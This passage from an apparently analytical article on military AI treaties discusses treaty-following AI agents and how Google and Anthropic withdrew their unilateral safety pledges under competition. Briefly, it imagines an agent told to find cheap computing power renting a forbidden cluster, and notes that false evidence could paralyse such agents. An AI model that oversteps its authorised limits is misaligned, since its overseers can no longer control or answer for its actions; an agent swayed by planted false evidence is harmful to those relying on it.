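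Once a state lawfully leaves a treaty, its AI agents no longer have a treaty to obey. If the designers made the restriction permanent, few governments would rely on the agents in a war. An enemy might also learn to paralyse them with false evidence that an attack would be illegal.

Treaty-following agents seem more useful against breaches that no leader has ordered. An agent told to find cheap computing power might rent a forbidden cluster or use a loophole that its government would be embarrassed to use. The article leaves open whether agents can interpret treaties reliably. It also mostly sets aside agents run by private companies, although a government could hire such a company.

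### Promises that companies dropped

States have not yet had a binding limit on military AI to abandon, but two AI companies have withdrawn promises they made. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, then a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Google declined to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with like-minded governments on AI that supports national security.

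Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be no safer.

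Google's promise lasted less than seven years and Anthropic's about two and a half. Both companies dropped their promises as AI became more valuable, and both gave competition as a reason, as the pessimists would expect. But these promises were unilateral, because Google's rivals had not agreed to stay out of weapons work and Anthropic's had not agreed to pause with it. The race was already under way when each company withdrew its pledge, so the withdrawals did not start it.

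In the exit model, without the prospect of a new arms race, only the exit cost of 2 discourages a party from breaking its promise, and the threshold falls from 5.3 to about 1.1. Anthropic's reason for changing its policy is also compatible with supporting a pause that binds everyone. The two cases are therefore good evidence that unilateral promises are fragile under competition, but much weaker evidence about agreements in which each side would lose the other's restraint by leaving.

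They also change what a government could do after it left an agreement. While Google's pledge was in force, a state that wanted autonomous weapons would have had to do without one of the strongest AI developers or pressure the company to change its policy. Google dropped the pledge in 2025, so a state could now offer it a contract.
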